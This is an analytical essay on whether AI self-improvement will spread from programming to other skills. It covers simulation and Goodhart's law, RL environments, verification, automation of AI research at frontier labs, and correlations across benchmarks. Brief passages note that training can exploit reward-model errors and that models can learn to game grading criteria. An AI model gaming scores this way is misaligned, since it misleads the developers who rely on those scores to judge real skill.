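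Reed's other answer, which doesn't depend on the record, is that an AI that learns a million times more from each example still learns nothing from no examples. This is true, but whether it applies is an empirical question, because for most skills the supply of examples is small, not zero. Suppose that learning to negotiate well takes a million practice rounds against real people, at $200 a round. That would cost $200 million, and finding enough people would be very hard. If a better algorithm cut the number of rounds to a thousand, the cost would fall to $200,000 and a developer could finish in a week or two.

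### Practising in a simulation

An AI might instead practise against simulated customers, voters or generals. Reed's main objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A school judged by its exam results will teach pupils to pass exams, and the results will then be a worse measure of what the pupils know. Similarly, an AI that improves itself against a simulated election will get better at winning simulated elections, but not necessarily at winning real ones. Reed asks how one version of Claude could ever tell from such a test that it had made the next version better at becoming president.

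A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer tries many training methods and keeps whichever one scores best in simulated negotiations. Each score is the method's true gain plus an error caused by flaws in the simulator. If gains and errors vary independently, along bell curves centred on zero, then the winner's expected true gain is

score × σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

where σ_t is the spread of the true gains and σ_e the spread of the errors. If the errors are twice as spread out as the gains, a method that appears to add ten points really adds two on average. That is slower than it looks, but it is still progress. Things get worse when training can exploit the errors, as it does with learned reward models, because the score can then keep rising while real skill stands still or falls.

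Part of this premise is conceptual, since nobody can confirm that a simulation predicts real negotiations without comparing it with some of them. How many comparisons are needed, and how much a model can learn between one and the next, are empirical questions. Reed points out that the maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the AI-written repairs that pass the benchmark's automatic grading, and he means this as a warning about every other skill. But programming ability has risen very fast while developers trained and tested models against checks of this kind, so a badly flawed score evidently doesn't prevent progress.

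Specialists in learning by trial and error also disagree about simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Javed call artificial training data "a big mistake". According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an AI has to keep updating its approximations from experience. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, instead expects robots to imitate people first and then practise in simulators built from real-world data. An isolated data centre would still need real-world data to build those simulators, but Vedder's forecast suggests that a modest amount could support a great deal of practice.

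Goodhart's law also applies to AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but that a model can score better without people finding it more useful. The best researchers balance many such measures at once, which he considers a very different skill. He concludes that progress will be closer to linear than explosive. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace counts against that forecast.

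### What only a market can produce

The last of the five premises applies an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek to AI. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could gather it. Reed argues that a product is good because people choose it, so until they choose, there is no information about its quality for even a very capable AI to collect. A simulator would have to include preferences that nobody has yet revealed.

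He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game about rival space empires that takes around twelve hours. He rarely plays it, and spends weeks beforehand planning every round with the help of online strategy threads. He says that by about the fifth minute, his plan is useless for predicting what will happen. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that leaves its data centre after a year of improving its own algorithms.

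Reed's opponents couldn't foresee the game either, and presumably one of them won. Uncertainty about what others will do limits people as much as it limits machines. No entrepreneur has seen the sales figures for a product that doesn't exist, but some entrepreneurs still choose better than others. An AI could match them by guessing about as well as they do, without knowing the answer in advance. The Hayekian point therefore limits how well anyone can plan, but by itself it doesn't establish whether AI will plan better or worse than people within that limit. Experienced entrepreneurs have one advantage over the isolated AI because they have been through earlier launches. But that is the argument about practice again, and it depends on the evidence about how far practice carries over.

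### Learning on the job

The most serious difficulty for Reed is that an AI might learn skills as it worked, as people do, which would make the lack of data beforehand much less important. He replies that researchers can't develop a good method of continual learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which he says evolution had but the data centre wouldn't provide.

Evolution is an awkward example for him. As Yudkowsky likes to point out, human brains can learn central banking and particle physics, though they didn't evolve to solve such problems. Developers can also test learning ability in-house. They could keep a programming language, a game and a branch of mathematics out of a model's training, then measure how fast it learns each one. Whether a method that did well on these tests would also do well at office politics is an empirical question.

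Patel thinks the decisive ability that AI models lack is learning on the job. In June 2025 he complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his production work, and that the models never improved with experience as a person would. In December he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He found it very implausible that automated researchers would invent it sooner while lacking "the basic learning capabilities that children have". This last argument is weak, because inventors often build things that do what they can't. For example, the programmers of the first chess computers to beat world champions would have lost to those champions themselves. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters, commenting on an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, also disputed that reinforcement learning has to be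 so different from the way people learn.

Some of this is already happening in programming. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, brought together three researchers in September, including Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. A Chinese write-up of the conversation, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports O'Neill's description of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours, Cursor runs a new version through its internal tests, then releases it to users if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't.

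O'Neill also explained why this is hard to extend to every customer and every task. After hundreds of small updates, most methods lead to "catastrophic forgetting", where the model loses general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the model less and so preserves more, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge thought that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep going back to train a new one. Sutton called forgetting "totally curable". None of the three seemed to think the obstacle was permanent. They expected the time between new models to shrink from months to weeks, then days, then hours. Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three or four years.

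### The models already at work

Reed's argument is about an isolated data centre, but no leading developer runs one. Their models already handle a huge number of conversations and tasks for paying customers. If AI lacks real-world experience, these companies have a way to get it while the self-reinforcing loop is running. Patel calls one version of this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which many copies of a model do different jobs and what they learn is added to a shared model.

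Running many copies of a model can speed up some kinds of practice. A salesperson who makes five calls a day, 250 days a year, makes 1,250 calls a year. Ten thousand copies of a model making one call each would gain eight years of that experience in a day. But they couldn't speed up a five-year drug trial, or find out this week whether a ten-year business plan was any good. Learning skills like these requires waiting for results, and more copies don't shorten the wait.

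The records that developers hold are also less informative than their quantity suggests. When someone asks for help with a difficult employee, the conversation contains the question and the advice, but usually not what happened afterwards. Customers who know the outcome may have good reasons not to share it, and Reed thinks this gives companies with proprietary data much more power than they realise. Patel complained in June 2026 that developers were "throwing away the most valuable data", meaning data from models doing real work. If so, part of the present lag exists because developers don't collect this data, and they could start to reduce it by asking users how things turned out.

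## The view that each skill must be trained for but can follow quickly

If the lag exists partly because developers haven't collected the right data, its length depends on what they choose to work on. People who hold the middle position emphasise this choice. They agree with Reed that practising code makes a model only a little better at persuasion, but they think developers can apply the method that worked for code to one field after another, and that automated researchers would apply it much faster.

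One writer on an online forum made the historical case for this in 2026. Until 2021 AI couldn't write working code, and even then it managed only short snippets. It couldn't do arithmetic reliably either. Five years later AI systems were writing software by themselves and settling old mathematical conjectures. The writer argues that, given this record, we should expect AI to gain new skills as well as improve at those it has. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust ten-year plans that assume AI will stay bad at something. But the record is little evidence about timing, and the writer declines to predict which skills come next. Code and mathematics are also unusually easy to check, so we would have seen much the same progress over the last five years even if harder-to-check skills were going to take another thirty years.

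### Slow for AI research, fast for everything else

Daniel Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, explains why neglected skills might arrive abruptly. The AI industry is small and can pursue only a few priorities, and every company serious about winning puts AI research first. These companies value other skills mainly as a way to raise or earn money. They automate more of AI research as soon as they can, so progress there is fairly steady, but they leave easy improvements in other fields unmade. Once AI systems do the research, companies can turn to those fields and make the improvements quickly, so a teacher or a novelist would experience automation more abruptly than an AI researcher. Paleka expected a year or two in which publicly available models would perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

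Paleka thinks broad, unplanned gains mostly belong to the past. From about 2019 to 2023, developers trained models on more and more internet text, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone aiming at particular skills. Since then, progress has depended on data and environments that developers choose deliberately. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise further at some point, but doubts that broad gains will return on the same scale, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to each other.

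The exception for earning money has turned out to be large. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for Epoch's newsletter early in 2026, and found that office work, such as filing expense reports, was already a major growth area. Training in skills that customers will pay for can evidently begin before AI research is finished. Paleka's argument applies better to skills that neither speed up research nor sell well.

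### What it takes to add a skill

Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do without it, however long they were given to think.

Training starts with an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and tasks to practise in it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Replica websites cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. Leading companies can afford this. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Keeping the quality up is harder. Barber and Denain heard complaints that copies of websites were buggy and that it was difficult to ensure contractors weren't leaving the work to a language model.

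Each attempt then needs a score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score tracks quality closely and ranks answers instead of just passing or failing them. Wei's example of something hard to verify is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. Developers can make checking easier by preparing in advance, as a teacher does by writing an answer key. For a legal memo, they might write a list of criteria for a second model to apply, though models can learn to game such a list. The proposal is a rule of thumb, though Wei calls it a law. His evidence is that AI has solved most published tests, and researchers tend to publish tests that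 are easy to check.

The model must also succeed occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

1 − (1 − p)^64

At p = 0.1% this is about 6%, so the model would learn from roughly one task in sixteen. At p = 2% it is 73%. A general improvement that raised the success rate by this much would therefore make an almost unteachable skill teachable. Users would hardly notice the improvement until the training began, since the model would still fail 98% of the time. Developers can also get a weak model started by training it on worked examples.

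The last requirement is computing power. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the cost of 64 attempts at one long task. At 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. The three writers, whose company is Mechanize, use the figure to argue for buying expensive environments. Greenblatt thinks it is too high for a typical task, because many tasks are shorter and $15 is a retail price.

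### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to add two skills to a model. One is filling in customs declarations, which a program can check against the rules in five seconds. The other is choosing sites for new shops, where the score is a shop's profit in its first year. For each skill, the developer plans 200 rounds of training, with 50 tasks a round and 64 attempts at each task. Each round starts with the model produced by the previous round, so it has to wait for that round's scores.

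If a round of customs declarations takes two hours, the training takes 400 hours, or about 17 days. The 10,000 tasks cost $10 million at $1,000 each, and computing costs another $4.8 million at $480 a task.

The same plan for shop sites would take 200 years and might involve opening 640,000 shops. Faster chips would shorten only the two hours. Scoring each shop on its first month's sales would cut the time to about 17 years, which is still far too long.

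Old records would help far more. With files on 10,000 past openings, the model could forecast each shop's profit from what people knew beforehand, and software could score the forecast in seconds because the actual profit is already known. Training would take weeks again. But the files would cover only sites that somebody chose to open, so the model might forecast ordinary shops very well and still miss a brilliant site that every chain had overlooked. A delay in results is therefore most serious for skills with few usable records, or where conditions have changed so much that old results mislead.

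### Handing the work to AI

An automated researcher could, in principle, do all of this itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale by giving AI agents a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve it, one powerful chip and ten hours. The agents had to find the data and choose the training method. In March, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2% across seven tests, up from 7.5% before training. The versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

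The agents did much better on some narrow skills. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison favors the agent because Google was building an all-round assistant, but the middle position requires only that AI can add one skill at a time.

These results also suggest that easy checking isn't enough for large gains. The best agent raised scores on function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, but on competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5%, although software can check both. Part of the reason is probably that the small models could solve hardly any of the mathematics problems to begin with.

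By November researchers had also automated much of the work of making environments. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built software that searched recent conference papers and an evaluation platform for usable datasets, and turned them into 281 environments in which an agent can practise training models. They then trained an open model on records of stronger models working in these environments. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95. This is directed training in how to train models, but it had two limits. The software discarded tasks whose scores varied too much between gradings, so it made environments only for tasks that were already easy to score. The trained model also improved only smaller models, not its own successor.

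### Separate skills or an integrated ability

How much work this takes depends on how many times developers have to repeat it. Greenblatt describes two extremes. At one, a skill is like a tool attached to the model. The model could write excellent routines for AI chips without relying much on anything else it knows, and a developer could copy the skill into a small and otherwise weak model. At the other, the skill comes from general reasoning and clever strategies that the model could use in a very different field after a little practice. Greenblatt thinks the skills today's models have trained on most are much closer to attached tools. He expects skills to be much better integrated by the time AI can automate virtually all cognitive work.

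If skills stay separate, a company that trains a model in contract negotiation, then sales, then diplomacy must do nearly the full amount of training each time. The model might also combine the skills badly. Someone running an election campaign, for example, has to persuade, forecast and understand election law, and also decide which of these matters most at the moment. If the model integrates its skills, each one makes the next easier to train, and the middle position becomes hard to distinguish from Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

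Greenblatt's experience with coding agents suggests that, for now, AI skills develop separately. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he says that models still have poor judgement in many fields, that good judgement in one field doesn't carry over well to another, and that judgement is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. These are one researcher's impressions, though he had spent months trying to automate his own research.

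### Sudden jumps, and in what order

If each skill must be trained for, a neglected skill should improve slowly and then jump once a developer trains for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's view implies that other skills will improve soon after AI research ability does, with much less need for anyone to work on them. Reed's view implies that they will improve gradually, as companies put AI to work in each field.

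Greenblatt doubted that better environments would cause a jump in overall AI progress. He argued that better environments had already driven much of the progress up to 2025, so the existing trend includes their effect. He also expected AI's help in building environments to grow gradually, with no critical threshold. But individual skills can still improve abruptly while overall progress stays smooth. If ten skills each go from poor to excellent in a different year, their average rises by the same amount every year.

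AI scores rose abruptly in 2026 on at least one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, leading models scored under 1%. In September OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, though scores depend on the set-up, and a later version of the model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard one. The rise fits the middle position, since software can score these puzzles automatically. But the jump alone doesn't show whether somebody trained for the task or the model became more capable in general.

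The order of the jumps should depend on how easily developers can check each skill and how much money they can make from it. For Bostrom's skills other than intelligence amplification, which developers already pursue directly, that gives roughly this order:

| Skill | When a score arrives | Commercial interest | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Often within minutes, from software | High, for defending systems | First |
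| Economic work | Quickly for forms and spreadsheets, after years for running a firm | Very high | Early for office tasks, late for management |
| Technology research | Quickly for calculations, after months or years for physical trials | High | Early for design on a computer, later for the rest |
| Persuasion | Within minutes, but only with real listeners or good simulations of them | High in sales, though a manipulative model is a liability | Middle |
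| Strategy | Often after years, with few comparable cases | Harder to turn into a product | Last |

Paid work has a more detailed ranking, an index by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei. According to King's College London, it rates almost 18,000 occupational tasks by how feasible it would be to build a training environment for them. In a few years it should be possible to see whether the jobs with high ratings were automated first.

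Easy checking may matter even more than the table suggests, because it helps a model while it works as well as in training. A coding agent can write its own tests, find its mistakes and keep going for weeks. Greenblatt thinks performance drops sharply between tasks the model can check itself and tasks only the developer can check, and drops much less between those and tasks the developer can't easily check either. For instance, a model could train on old court cases with known verdicts, but during a new trial it couldn't test whether the jury believed it. Persuasion would then trail programming even after good training.

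There is still little evidence that ease of checking explains the unevenness. One analyst had a language model rate METR's test tasks on about 25 features, including how easily an agent could check its own work, then looked for features that made tasks unexpectedly easy or hard for AI. Almost none showed a clear effect. But all of the tasks were graded automatically and nearly all involved software, so the analysis couldn't compare coding with work such as diplomacy.

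Commercial interest can also change much faster than ease of checking. If a government decided to pay for an AI strategist, or automated researchers cut the price of a task from $1,000 to $1, developers might start training for skills that aren't worth the trouble today. They would still have to wait for the results of any untried strategy.

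## How far programming ability has carried over to AI research

AI research uses the same tools as programming and much of the same knowledge, and AI developers want to automate it more than any other work. If gains in programming ability spread to other fields, they should therefore appear in AI research first.

### How much of the loop is running

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, the company reported in a securities filing that October. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was above 80% in May, and in the low single digits before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the October filing.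 Anthropic warns that counting lines rewards quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Coding is only part of the work, so in September the company published a broader estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It found that Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes most of the method:

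1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

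The index then weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a broad prompt and a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, but over 90% was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person.

Claude graded its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The index also counts work that has passed a threshold, so a modest improvement can move many kinds of task past it within a few months. The rise from under 1% therefore does not necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times better at research.

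In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this was on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

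Staff impressions are less reliable evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

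A large increase in output can produce a small increase in progress because experiments still need time on scarce chips. How small is a matter of dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied that it would take something like 40 times. Suppose, as a simplification, that

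speed of progress = (speed of labour)^a

Redwood's guess then gives a = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43, and Anthropic's gives a = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19. If AI made everyone a hundred times as fast, progress would be about seven times as fast with the first value and 2.4 times as fast with the second. Either way, most of the potential gain from faster labour would be lost unless the experiments also got better.

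### Uneven success on research tasks

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks from researchers without human intervention. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks suit an agent and changing what they hand over.

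Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users. The second task is programming, so coding, like the rest of research, is not yet fully automated. Some of the difference may reflect harder assignments, since serving code has to be fast and correct across many chips at once.

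Models are very good at making AI software run faster when they can time every attempt themselves and someone has already defined success. Anthropic tests this by giving each new model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to speed up the code while ensuring that it still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

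People still do most of the work of deciding what to do. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text the company's agents produced by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. In interviews for the November instalment, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

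### Research taste

These complaints are about research taste. Suppose two researchers have the same chips, write equally good code, and have time for 20 experiments each. One learns something useful from ten of them and the other from two. The first makes five times as much progress, and better programming would do little to help the second catch up.

The AI Futures Project's model treats taste in roughly this way, as the value a company gets from each experiment. Taste grows with "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Using the m introduced earlier, the relationship is roughly

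value per experiment ∝ (effective compute)^m

If m were 0.3, each tenfold increase in effective compute would double the value of an experiment, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A thousandfold increase would multiply the value by about eight. The effect is the same whether the increase comes from using more chips or from using them more efficiently.

Under this formula, the AI's taste improves as models improve in general, without separate training. The model thus assumes that improvement spreads from programming to AI research, the closest field, and leaves open only how fast. The time between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher also depends on the coder's initial taste and on how much automated coding speeds up research. The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

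Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that research taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, taste would still improve with more computing power, but it would fall further behind coding.

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research taste, the ability to choose a good next step. It found 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

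Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing which problem to spend a year on.

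Claude has done very well at proposing experiments when it had a clear score to aim for. In another Anthropic project, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

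The agents had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. When each attempt takes little time and compute and produces a score, a researcher with mediocre judgment about which experiments to run can compensate by trying more of them. That doesn't work if an experiment occupies a large share of the company's chips for a month.

### Long tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that AIs can complete much longer software tasks when the work is easy to check and needs no new ideas. He uses METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that the horizon for these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a third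 to half as long as on METR's.

Anthropic gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Applying Greenblatt's ratios would give six working weeks on easily checked software and four to six hours on typical company work, a 40- to 60-fold difference. The ratios are one researcher's estimates, and the horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter.

Greenblatt thinks the main reason is that the AI can keep testing and repairing its own work, so a bad decision slows the project but seldom ruins it. He tried this on two programs that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. It sometimes set poor priorities or stopped too soon, and he had to remind it to keep going.

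The same set-up did much worse on a task from AI research, although that task was also easy to check. The AI had to improve something people had already optimised heavily, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Easy checking evidently helps most when many small repairs add up to a solution.

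Public records of algorithmic efficiency fit this result. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected records for seven problems, including training a small language model, compressing text and playing chess. None showed a clear acceleration, although all seven are easy to score and language models had contributed to two of the records. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so progress inside them may look different.

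Greenblatt thinks little of today's AI research consists of easily checked tasks that need no new ideas. Writing a fast version of an architecture from a precise description and building simple internal tools both qualify. Speeding up a full-scale training run doesn't, because testing a change takes an expensive experiment. He is unsure about building training environments, because it isn't easy to tell whether one is good. This uncertainty affects how likely it is that automated researchers will quickly train models in one new skill after another.

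Even so, weak research taste may not hold the loop back for long. Greenblatt understands that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with modest taste would speed it up a lot. Anthropic similarly argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it.

### From neighbouring skills to distant ones

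Programming and AI research are closely related, yet ability has carried over unevenly from one to the other. Models that can do months of well-specified coding are poor at deciding which experiment is worth running. Persuasion and strategy have much less in common with programming, so this is a reason to doubt that transfer alone will bring them up to the same level. The successes in AI research don't clearly show transfer either, because developers deliberately train models for this work. Developers also employ experts in AI research and see the results of their own experiments, advantages they lack in most other professions.

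How far a skill lags behind programming seems to depend more on how easily the AI can check its work, and how much the work needs a new idea, than on how closely the skill resembles programming. Speeding up a training script and choosing the next experiment both require knowledge of neural networks, yet models are far better at the first. An AI could therefore become an expert hacker before it has good research taste, even though hacking looks less like programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that skills whose results are harder to check may not have sped up similarly.

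Even when agents' ability is uneven across tasks, the lag between those tasks can be short. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If researchers were handing over similar work throughout, success on the longer tasks lagged success on the shorter ones by less than seven months.

Evidence from today's models also can't settle whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon master everything else, because today's models don't have the excellent research taste that such a researcher would have. If models' taste improves only after years of training on AI research itself, judgement in business or politics will probably need its own training too. But if it improves simply because models get larger and better, as the AI Futures Project assumes, judgement in those fields could improve at the same time.

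## Whether abilities rise together across tests

Models' scores in very different fields mostly rise together, but the reason is hard to establish. Models may be improving in general rather than skill by skill, or developers may be working on every field separately at the same time.

### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they line up perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. The table gives scores for four invented models. Each test has an average score of 50.

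| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Coding and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.67. Better coders tend to be better mathematicians, but D scores 40 points higher than C at coding and no higher at mathematics.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, or spread, between models. Here the three tests get equal weight, so the first component is each model's average: 20, 40, 60 and 80. The squared differences between the scores and their overall mean of 50 add up to 6,800. Predicting each score from the model's average leaves squared errors totaling 800, so the first component accounts for 88% of the variance. The second component, coding minus mathematics, accounts for the other 12%. A and D score 10 points above their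 averages in coding and 10 points below them in mathematics, while B and C do the reverse.

Researchers call a dominant first component a general factor. Even with a general factor, one ability can lag behind another. Halving every writing score in the table would leave the correlations unchanged, but no model would score above 40 in writing. Similarly, persuasion could rise in step with programming and still be years behind it relative to human experts.

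Epoch AI has calculated correlations between real models' scores on different tests, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. It used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.79 for two tests in the same field and 0.68 for two tests in different fields. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore a good guide to its rank on a mathematics test, and only slightly worse than its rank on another mathematics test would be. Because of this pattern, Epoch AI combines tests, currently 41 of them, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

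In the component analysis from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance in test scores. The tests that contributed most to it all had positive and fairly similar weights. For example, a set of graduate-level science questions had a weight of 0.30, a coding test 0.29, and the hardest tier of a research mathematics test 0.19. Epoch AI estimated each of the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the results look more orderly than they are.

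A second, weaker component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, but weak at advanced mathematics and at understanding images and video. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If so, Anthropic made its models unusually good at agentic programming without also making them unusually good at mathematics, even though software can check both kinds of work.

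Claude's weakness in mathematics didn't last. The newest Claude among those five was Opus 4, from May 2025. Eighteen months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. We can't tell from the correlations whether Anthropic trained its models harder on mathematics in the meantime or whether they became more capable overall.

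### Models released years apart

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two companies each release one model a year, one concentrating on coding and the other on mathematics.

| Year | X: coding | X: mathematics | Y: coding | Y: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2024 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 2025 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2026 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

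Among models from the same year, those with higher coding scores have lower math scores, a correlation of −1. Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.90 because the 2026 models beat the 2023 models on every test.

Epoch AI warns that its own figures depend partly on the range of models each test covers. METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other tests.

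Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component explained 90% of the variance across five tests and 19 models before this correction and 77% after it, which is still more than the 40–60% typical of mental tests on people. So models that score above the line on one test tend to do so on the others too.

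Some models may score higher across tests because they are bigger. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and argued that the dominant factor behind scores across tests is largely a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when he let size influence each ability separately.

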